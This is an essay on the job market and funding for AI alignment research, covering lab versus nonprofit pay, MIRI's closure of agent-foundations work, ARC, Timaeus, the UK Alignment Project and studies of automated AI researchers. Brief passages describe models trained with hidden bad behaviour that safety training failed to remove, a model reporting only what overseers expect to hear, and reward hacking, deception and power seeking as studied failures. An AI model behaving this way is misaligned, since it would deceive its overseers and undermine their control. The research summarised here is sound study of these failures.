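In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers from its rivals for a new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered people at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was not a neutral source, since he was trying to keep those people. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told his staff that only a few very senior recruits got offers on that scale, and that the offers weren't simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, publicly denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus.

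Newspapers later reported larger offers from Meta. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, as much as $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate. The figures came from journalists' sources, and Meta confirmed none of them.

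We know more about how the other labs responded. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that the company was adjusting its pay. That August, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special bonuses, some worth millions, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would not match offers to individuals because it pays people at the same level the same amount and exceptions would be unfair.

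None of this was specifically about alignment researchers, whose advertised salaries changed much less. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Alignment* post listed a salary of $295,000 to $440,000 in May 2025, just before Meta's offers became public. Its current alignment post has the same minimum and a maximum about 14% higher. Anthropic's minimum for alignment science rose from $280,000 in a 2024 advertisement, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, to $350,000 in 2026, but its maximum fell from $600,000 to $500,000.

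If Meta pushed up pay for alignment work, it probably did so through equity and bonuses. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards could account for much of that average, and no lab has published a figure for its alignment team.

### How a gap between employers can favour experiments

Even a very large pay gap between labs and nonprofits needn't favour either experimental or theoretical research. In a hypothetical field, every lab job pays $400,000 and every nonprofit job pays $180,000, regardless of the type of research. The labs have 95 jobs for experimenters and 5 for theorists, and the nonprofits have 75 and 25. Experimenters then earn about $303,000 on average and theorists about $217,000, though no employer pays theorists less than experimenters. If the labs gave 25 of their 100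 jobs to theorists, as the nonprofits do, both groups would average $290,000.

The advertisements suggest that real employers behave somewhat like this. Timaeus pays theorists and experimenters on the same scale, and a senior theorist at the Alignment Research Center could earn more than some experimenters at OpenAI. The main difficulty for theorists is that few of the well-paid jobs are open to them. The Alignment Research Center has only four permanent staff, whereas Kidd said in January that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year.

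Experimental skill would be expensive even if nobody thought experiments were the best way to reduce risk. METR (2026) advertises $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to run its cloud computing, and the minimum is almost the same as for its researchers. Applicants need eight years' experience with such systems, while familiarity with AI safety is nice to have. Someone with that background could work for almost any large software company, so METR has to compete with all of them. In an older form for general applicants, METR promised pay competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area, excluding equity. It now promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page.

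Even if METR's managers decided that theory was more useful, they would still have to pay these rates for engineers. High pay for experimental skill therefore tilts the field toward experiments, though we can't tell from this how many people it draws into that work.

Mathematicians also have well-paid alternatives, for instance at trading firms, which may be one reason the Alignment Research Center pays as well as it does. But a theorist has to leave alignment to take a trading job, while an experimenter can earn a lab's salary and stay in the field.

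Some of what labs offer, such as a research budget, is also of little use to someone proving theorems about idealised agents. An Anthropic fellow's budget comes to about $60,000 over four months, nearly as much as her stipend. That is probably more than many experimenters need, since MATS fellows can apply for up to $12,000 of computing and Kidd said most of them spend much less.

### Five years at a lab and at a nonprofit

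The lowest salaries advertised for researchers are $350,000 at Anthropic and $150,000 at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Assume that a researcher choosing between these salaries would also get equity worth $200,000 a year at the lab. For a single person in California in 2026, income and payroll taxes would take roughly 39% of the lab salary, 32% of the nonprofit salary and 50% of the equity, because the equity would be added to an already high income.

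With no pay rises, after five years she would have taken home

- nonprofit: 5 × $150,000 × 0.68 = $510,000
- lab salary: 5 × $350,000 × 0.61 = $1,067,500
- lab equity: 5 × $200,000 × 0.50 = $500,000

She would be about $1.06 million better off at the lab. If the equity became worthless, her advantage would fall to about $558,000. If it tripled in value before she paid tax on it and sold it, her advantage would be about $2.06 million at the same tax rate. Equity in a private company is hard to value and often hard to sell.

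METR is a nonprofit that can nearly match the labs' salaries, but it has no equity to offer. On its minimum salary of $286,000, taxed at about 37%, she would take home roughly $901,000 in five years. The lab would then be ahead by $667,000, with only $167,000 of that from salary and the other three-quarters from equity.

She could also take the lab job and give some of the money away. Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of equity, within limits. In the example, once she could sell her equity, she could donate $150,000 a year and still have more left than if she had taken the nonprofit job. That donation would be enough to pay a theorist at the bottom of the Alignment Research Center's salary range. Nobody seems to have counted how many lab employees do this.

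### Whether money changes what people study

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists will accept less money for more freedom. He surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts and compared the job offers each had received. He did this because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which can hide the tradeoff when salaries are compared across firms. Offers to the same biologist paid substantially less when the employer let scientists pursue and publish their own research, even when Stern excluded university jobs.

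Stern found that the scientists' taste for research outweighed any upward effect of freedom to publish on their wages. Such freedom could raise wages if firms that take part in open science become more productive and share the gains with their staff. Stern's result suggests that a nonprofit that lets people choose their own questions can recruit good researchers without matching a lab's pay. But the biologists were choosing among fairly ordinary jobs. Someone who would give up at most a quarter of a $350,000 salary for more freedom would still turn down any job that paid less than $262,500, and many nonprofit salaries are well below that.

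People with strong views about which research matters should be the most willing to take the pay cut. If so, money mainly affects researchers who could happily work on several agendas, probably including many who are early in their careers.

The evidence on research topics covers AI in general, not alignment specifically. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed a large collection of AI preprints and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research but had more influence, judging by citations. Companies concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods and on the social and ethical consequences of AI.

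This pattern is consistent with rich employers pulling a field toward the work they find useful. But companies may have chosen deep learning because it worked better, and its record since 2020 makes that explanation hard to dismiss. The study also can't show whether researchers changed topic after joining a company or were already working on deep learning when they were hired.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 paper by Mateos-Garcia, Stathoulopoulos, Roman Jurowetzki and Daniel Hain, found that more researchers were leaving universities for companies than were going the other way, and that the gap was growing. Deep learning researchers and those with more citations were more likely to leave. So companies seem to have narrowed their research at least partly by choosing whom to hire. If labs also hire selectively in alignment, a large pay gap could give the field many more experimenters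 without changing any theorist's interests.

Some researchers change the kind of work they do when they change employer. At MIRI in 2019, Evan Hubinger helped write an influential conceptual paper about how a trained model might come to have goals of its own. He later joined Anthropic, where he and his colleagues trained models with hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. His salary may have had little to do with the change. By then, language models were good enough for testing some of the ideas he had written about, and Anthropic had the computing power to do it.

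### People who leave the money behind

Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton both had the experimental experience that labs pay for, but chose to work on theory. Christiano led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Hilton also left OpenAI for the centre, where he is now vice president of research. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, he has a doctorate in set theory and worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on training models with human feedback.

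Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, spent two years at OpenAI on leave from the University of Texas and then went back. A tenured professor can do this at little risk, since the university keeps the job open. A postdoc who leaves for a lab has no post to return to, and she may struggle to get another if she publishes little at the lab.

Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose even more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. He went on to forecast how AI might develop, so we can learn little about theory from his case, but it shows that even a great deal of money may not keep someone at an employer they disagree with.

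These are people whose departures became well known. Nobody has published a count of alignment researchers who wanted to leave a lab but stayed for the money, and most of them would have no reason to say so.

The growth of lower-paying nonprofits is broader evidence that many capable people will accept less pay for a mission they care about. Kidd said FAR.AI was doubling in size every year, even though he thought it paid far less than the labs. MATS was also doubling, on salaries he described as nowhere near METR's. However, some of the people these nonprofits hired may not have had an offer from a lab, in which case they didn't turn down higher pay.

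## Theory groups and the UK Alignment Project

Most of the nonprofits that grow despite modest salaries want to hire experimenters. A theorist willing to accept low pay still needs an employer who wants theory, and there have never been many. Theory could have stayed small for lack of recruits, money or results. MIRI, the best-known agent foundations group, still had money when it ended its technical research, and its leaders blamed slow progress.

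### How MIRI found mathematicians and programmers

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, according to its 2024 strategy update. Universities didn't teach the subject, so MIRI looked for people who were good at mathematics and gave them its problems. It held workshops where visitors worked on open questions for several days, paid for small local groups to do the same, and later ran a summer fellowship with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning. Scott Garrabrant, a doctoral student in mathematics in Los Angeles, belonged to a local group there before MIRI hired him, so MIRI could judge him by his work on its own problems.

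Garrabrant and four colleagues went on to write *Logical Induction* (2016), probably MIRI's best-known technical result. The paper asks how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. They treated each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true, and described a way to set prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The procedure is far too slow for practical use, but the paper shows that consistent reasoning of this kind is possible in principle.

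In 2017 MIRI turned to research that needed much more engineering. It looked for programmers, with or without a background in alignment, and especially for those who used Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. It also helped run free workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, partly to find staff. MIRI kept most of the research secret, so outsiders can't judge it. At the end of 2020 it announced that the effort had largely failed, because neither of its two leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still had enough hope for it.

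Agent foundations had therefore stopped being MIRI's main priority seven years before the team closed. Publication incentives can't explain the change, since MIRI gave up most of the credit it could have earned by publishing.

### Why MIRI ended its technical research

*MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time. MIRI now prioritized public communication and policy, though it still meant to support some technical research. At the end of June, the agent foundations team left. MIRI explained in a later newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally backed the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's managers had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided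 to part ways.

MIRI was not short of money. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years of its new plans. It had spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2023. At a hypothetical $2 million a year, the reserves could have funded a ten-person theory team for eight years if MIRI had given up its other plans. It hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because it had reduced its research ambitions and didn't need one.

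MIRI wasn't short of researchers either, because it had a team to let go. The remaining explanation is slow progress. MIRI said that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the wider field. Since the wider field is mostly experimental, MIRI was not endorsing experiments over theory. Someone who expected superhuman AI in fifty years could agree with MIRI about the pace of the work and still want to fund it.

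At least one MIRI employee did not think the theory had disappointed. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, the employee described the agent foundations team as "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee was speaking personally, and had an obvious reason to defend MIRI's record to potential donors. But influencing how people think about agents is a plausible result for theory, though it's hard to weigh against a working safety method.

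MIRI based its decision on a judgement about usefulness, so it isn't an example of tilt. What happened to the researchers afterwards is a better test of the job market. Garrabrant and others planned to continue independently. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to MIRI's deliberations about the team, and then to applying for grants and looking for work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, now works on human genetics.

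An experienced engineer who lost a job at one lab in 2024 could have applied to several others, but Demski had spent years on agent foundations and had almost nobody to apply to. A month or two of searching isn't long by the standards of academic hiring, so his case doesn't show that funders had rejected theory. But MIRI's closure may have made the search harder, because a funder who knew little about agent foundations might have concluded from its founders' loss of hope that the whole approach was flawed, although their main objection was that it would take too long.

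### ARC, Timaeus and the ways into theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for people who are good at mathematics or theoretical computer science, and in early 2022 it tried to find them through a competition. It published a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model has information that its overseers can't see and may report only what they would expect to hear. Entrants had to propose a training method that would make the model report that information. ARC then looked for a case in which the method would fail. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, mostly in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

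Entrants didn't need a degree, a reference or a computer cluster, and ARC could see how they responded to a hard theoretical problem. But someone had to read all 197 proposals, and only a reader who understands the problem well will notice an original but badly written idea. ARC has about four researchers, so it can't review that many proposals often.

ARC's early funding was small by the standards of a frontier lab. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which copies the funder's record, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million over two years in November 2022. That $625,000 a year would employ four researchers at the bottom of ARC's present salary range, with little left over. ARC also had other money, including an earlier grant from the same funder. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 to run safety work at the US government's main AI agency but has since returned.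 *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes leading ARC as his primary role and ARC's work as "a theoretical backup plan for alignment" in case today's methods fail completely.

Timaeus grew out of singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe developed to explain learning in models such as neural networks, where many different settings of the internal parameters produce the same behaviour. A central result says, roughly, that learning from n examples favours solutions with a low value of

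F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose one solution has an error 0.001 lower than another but a λ that is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, the more accurate solution gains 10 from its lower error and loses about 92 for its complexity, so the simpler one wins. With a million examples it gains 1,000 and loses about 138, so the accurate one wins. The favoured solution can therefore change as data accumulates, even though no single example was important. Timaeus looks for such changes in trained networks. Strictly speaking, the formula describes an idealised form of learning, and whether it describes ordinary training well enough is partly an experimental question.

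A mathematician can start on this without knowing much machine learning, but Timaeus also needs people to measure λ in real models. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured mathematics post to do the work, which very few people in his position would do.

Mathematicians who aren't ready to change jobs can get to know the field at Iliad, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped found Timaeus, organised the first one in Berkeley in 2024 for more than 100 people, and a second followed in 2025. Theorists can meet people there who might supervise them or write them a reference that an alignment employer will trust, but the conference doesn't provide them with a salary.

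Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, runs a longer programme in which researchers from fields such as physics, neuroscience, biology and philosophy spend about three months applying what they know to AI risk with a mentor. Most have a doctorate or are working towards one, so it asks for more academic experience than MATS but doesn't require strong engineering skills. It has also given some researchers longer appointments as affiliates. The neuroscientist Adam Shai began with a small grant and then became an affiliate. He worked with the physicist Paul Riechers on how language models represent uncertainty about what process is generating their text, and the two then founded Simplex. Theirs is a successful case, and many other fellows presumably returned to their old subjects.

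These groups rely on only a few funders. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a list of projects backed by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes Murfet's work at Timaeus, Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory at CORAL and a project at Dovetail Research. If ARIA changed its priorities, three of the best-known theory groups would lose support at the same time.

### The UK's Alignment Project

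To involve far more researchers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, a fund for alignment and control research anywhere in the world, with £15 million from several sources. The Alignment Project said it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its agenda includes questions for particular disciplines, which UK AISI arranged roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. An expert in computational complexity could look up problems in her own subject without having to work out how it related to AI.

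The fund had grown to £27 million when it announced its first awards in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, and public bodies in Canada and Australia among the backers. The advisory board included the theoretical computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an organisation known for experiments on AI control.

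OpenAI mostly hires experimenters, but it pays for theory elsewhere. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that today's methods may fail to scale as expected, which would make it especially important for people outside the labs to do foundational and conceptual work whose failures aren't correlated with the labs' own. This matches the division of labour that Rohin Shah favoured at Google DeepMind, except that OpenAI also pays some of the outsiders. OpenAI's contribution would employ one researcher for roughly 15 years at the top salary in its alignment job advertisement, about $500,000 a year, not counting equity.

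UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, not much more than the share of applicants who got into MATS that summer. If the 60 projects received the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000. They seem to have received all of it, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes the sum as awarded and gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant.

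These numbers weaken the idea that the theory field is small because few people want to work in it. They don't refute it, because AISI hasn't said how many of the 800 were theorists or how many had never worked on alignment before. The first-stage application also took little effort, since it asked for a project outline and a rough budget. A professor who already writes grant proposals might apply to anything relevant.

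AISI names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields represented, but its announcement gives no count by discipline. It describes three quite different projects at length. The first is recognisably theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the economics of setting rules so that self-interested participants behave well, to questions such as what an AI system should remember or forget about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a network will learn. They start from physics but plan to test the method at a meaningful scale. The third project, at Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks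 them.

Only one of these three is mainly theoretical. AISI probably chose them for variety, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other 57 are. The fund didn't promise to favour theory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) answers an applicant with "No preference; both are viable." Equal treatment of theory and experiment can still matter a lot to a theorist who keeps reading job advertisements that all ask for Python.

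Some features of the selection may have favoured established researchers and predictable work. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Applicants needed a track record, a realistic plan and clear, tangible outputs. A well-published complexity theorist can easily show a record and promise new theorems, but someone who thinks nobody has yet stated the alignment problem properly would have more trouble naming outputs in advance. According to the published timetable, AISI would notify first-stage applicants of the outcome a week after the deadline, which is little time to study hundreds of unfamiliar ideas.

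The application process also gave theorists some help. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with an AISI researcher, who then took no part in the final decision. An economist with a good model but a naive view of AI could correct that view without losing her chance of a grant. This takes a lot of expert time, but it lets a funder consider people whose first proposals show that they are new to the field.

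AISI's page for the fund lists awards but no findings so far, which isn't surprising because the first grants were announced in February and the fund generally recommended projects of 6 to 24 months. A greater concern is whether there will be a second round. The UK government said in February that it would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also told researchers to expect it. AISI now says on the fund's main page that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason there, but Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026, hired some of its first staff from the alignment team that had run the fund, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. That may have left AISI without enough people to run the fund again.

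### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Most scientists have spent years learning the methods and literature of one subject, so they need a reason to move to another. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get them to move. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also sets money aside for particular topics and invites scientists to apply. Myers compared the text of these invitations with scientists' earlier work to measure how far each scientist would have to move. He then estimated how the chance of applying fell with that distance and rose with the money on offer.

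Comparing the two effects shows how much more money a funder must offer to attract researchers to a less familiar topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the money raises the number of applicants by 25%, and that moving the topic one step further from researchers' past work cuts it by 20%. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, a funder who moves the topic one step has to double the money to keep the same number of applicants, and one who moves it two steps has to quadruple the money.

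Myers found that scientists need a substantial amount of expected funding to work on even slightly different topics. But he also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and that their better output might more than make up for the extra cost. A funder who pays a good mathematician to think about alignment might therefore get value for money, even if the same sum would have paid for more work by people already in the field.

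The scientists he studied did biomedical research, where a new topic may require new equipment, animals or staff. A mathematician needs fewer of these, so it may take less money to get her to switch topics. But a biologist who takes NIH money to work on a related disease can still publish in journals that her department respects. An alignment theorist may have no such journal, and she risks losing touch with the people in her field who will decide on her next job.

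The funder can also reduce the distance by writing questions in the language of researchers' own fields. AISI did this with complexity theory and economics, which let researchers keep most of their existing methods. Bergemann and Morris can study AI systems as participants in a mechanism and still publish the result as economics. This makes recruitment easier, but it may limit the range of research the fund gets. Experts tend to choose the part of alignment that resembles their own subject, and the most important problem may not closely resemble any existing subject. Some researchers had little distance to cover. LawZero was already an alignment organisation, and Ganguli had been among the recipients of an earlier alignment grant programme from Open Philanthropy.

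### Coefficient Giving's technical safety money

That earlier programme gave $15.7 million to projects "working with deep learning systems", which excluded research on idealised agents that made no reference to such systems. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the field's largest philanthropic funder, so its rules affect which research people propose. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million at the exchange rate of the time.

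In February 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a much larger call for proposals on technical safety. It expected to spend about $40 million within five months, or more if it received enough good applications. Most of the 21 research areas it listed were experimental, such as testing whether models pretend to be aligned, or monitoring what happens inside them. Two were largely theoretical. One was about estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal computations, much as ARC wants to do, and the other was about why training leads networks to some solutions and not others. Two more areas, on clarifying the risks and on entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, were open to conceptual work.

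Theory, narrowly defined, therefore had about 10% of the areas, and theory and conceptual work together had 19%. Both figures are higher than theorists' share of the staff in McAleese's census, even on the broad count. But they are shares of the areas, not of the money, and theory could have received much less than 10% of the $40 million if few theorists applied or if they asked for small grants because they needed no computing. A list of areas shows what a funder will consider, but researchers also have to believe that it's worth applying.

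A $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is harder to reconcile with a general bias against theory. The funder gave it in July 2026 to Resolution, which had just merged with Timaeus. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is about 20 times MIRI's highest annual spending from 2019 to 2023. Much of the money will go to computing and engineering rather than to mathematicians, because Resolution plans to combine theory with heavy use of AI systems to carry out the research. Even so, Resolution argues that a proof can be worth a thousand experiments, and it makes theory central to its plan.

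For the leading philanthropic funder, a general lack of money no longer explains why there are so few theorists, though it may still explain why there are few of certain kinds. Resolution's founders have backgrounds in learning theory and research on supervising AI systems, and a theorist with a different approach has to persuade them or find another funder. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a small budget for funding good alignment research elsewhere. This could help an independent theorist, but it would also make her partly dependent on the judgement of a group with its own agenda.

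### Projects and lasting posts

A grant can fund a researcher's time on alignment without giving her a permanent job in it. Suppose a postdoc costs £110,000 a year including overheads, an invented but realistic figure. The Alignment Project's average grant would then pay for two postdocs for about two years. If all 60 projects spent their money this way, they would support about 120 alignment postdocs, none of whom would get a permanent post from the grant.

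The fund's terms would also give very little security to a new PhD graduate deciding whether to spend her career on alignment. UK AISI allowed salaries for fixed-term staff and students working on a project, but didn't intend to fund a four-year PhD. For projects it funded directly, it recommended only four to six months. It pays monthly in arrears, subject to progress reports, and normally wanted work to begin about two weeks after everyone had signed, though it would allow time for recruitment. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. These are sensible ways to look after public money, and they suit someone who already has a job.

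The problem is reversed for tenured professors, who don't need AISI to create posts for them but can return to their previous subjects when the money runs out. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi, all established members of the university's faculty. The grant will have a lasting effect if they keep working on alignment, or if their students do and find a department that values the work enough to offer them a permanent post.

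Permanent posts in independent nonprofits are only as secure as the nonprofit. MIRI employed theorists for over a decade, but ended their jobs within months once its leaders lost hope. Resolution has $108 million in base funding, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. If it had 60 staff at a hypothetical average salary of $400,000, salaries would cost $24 million a year. The base grant would then last four and a half years with nothing spent on computing, which is longer than most academic grants but shorter than a career. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, though Resolution hopes to raise more elsewhere.

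Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Even 40 would be more than the 32 theorists in the 2025 census's broad count. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months, but many of them came from AISI and Timaeus and were already working on alignment. To fill the remaining positions without depleting other theory groups, Resolution will have to recruit mathematicians and computer scientists from outside alignment, as MIRI once did, or hire engineers.

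## Automated researchers and the value of experimental skill

Resolution plans to have AI systems carry out much of its research. If that works, it may need fewer engineers than a similar group would have needed two years ago, and the same could be true of other alignment employers. These employers have mostly hired people who can run experiments, a skill that may be less valuable once models can do it. Much of the best evidence on how well models do research comes from two studies of Claude Opus 4.8, which did very well at one kind of research and badly at another.

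### Agents with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude could find training methods that make other models behave better. The paper covers ten failures that researchers already know how to measure. Four concern honesty: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. The others are jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), privacy violations, social bias, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

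For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could also see what the other copies had tried. A monitor blocked methods that used benchmark questions or copied answers from a stronger model. Methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities didn't count.

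The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which a weak result on any one benchmark lowers more than it would the ordinary average. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%.

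Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures. Anthropic reports in its own summary that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also helped on benchmarks Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average.

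Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who saw that result could often have adjusted her method and tried again, as Claude did. Claude's figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so part of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points (an invented figure), the best score would be about eight points too high, while the best of four would be about three points too high.

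Anthropic's most striking numbers, which are for deception, exaggerate the difference further. Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's ideas. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That would put the best human idea between 65% and 71%, depending on what "20% better" means.

Employers may care more about the costs than about who won. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five copies of Claude working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours. Even if a good researcher with two days to revise her method could match Claude, few employers would pay her to do this kind of search by hand.

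Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let Claude choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. But Claude had read the published literature in every run, and 98% of its methods for sycophancy used one published technique. People had also chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks. The result suggests that Claude didn't need a person to suggest a method, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have decided what to measure. The title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the important qualification "well-characterized".

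### Agents with a question to answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run Claude, and further credit for experiments. For each paper, one of the original authors then graded the agents' version as a conference reviewer would.

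The agents did the engineering themselves, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and they produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

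The agents started with hypotheses much like the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on data they had picked by hand or made up. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

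This looks like a lack of research taste. The agents could think of a promising question, but they couldn't tell when a weak experiment had failed to answer it. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders had co-authored the study, had spent months on their own answers, and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults. They plan to try newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the finding may soon be out of date.

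The main runs in both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. The most obvious of several differences between the studies is that Chen's agents got a numerical result after every attempt, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether they had learned anything.

Day-to-day work at OpenAI falls somewhere between the two. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

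That figure leaves out the tasks that failed. If, hypothetically, 60% of such tasks succeeded, the agents completed fewer than 30% of all the tasks without human intervention. But some interventions may have been unnecessary, because people like to steer. OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure its own staff. Its figures also cover the whole research organisation, so they may not describe alignment work well.

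### Where the scarce skill might move

One prediction is that choosing questions will become the scarce skill. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of building and running experiments and 20 hours of deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents cut the 80 hours to 8, judgement rises from 20% of the work to 71%. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed in late 2025 also thought connectors would become more valuable.

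This wouldn't necessarily help theorists. People who choose experiments well have usually run a lot of them, so labs might keep hiring experimenters, but for their judgement. Mathematicians would benefit only if employers also wanted answers to the kinds of questions they are good at asking.

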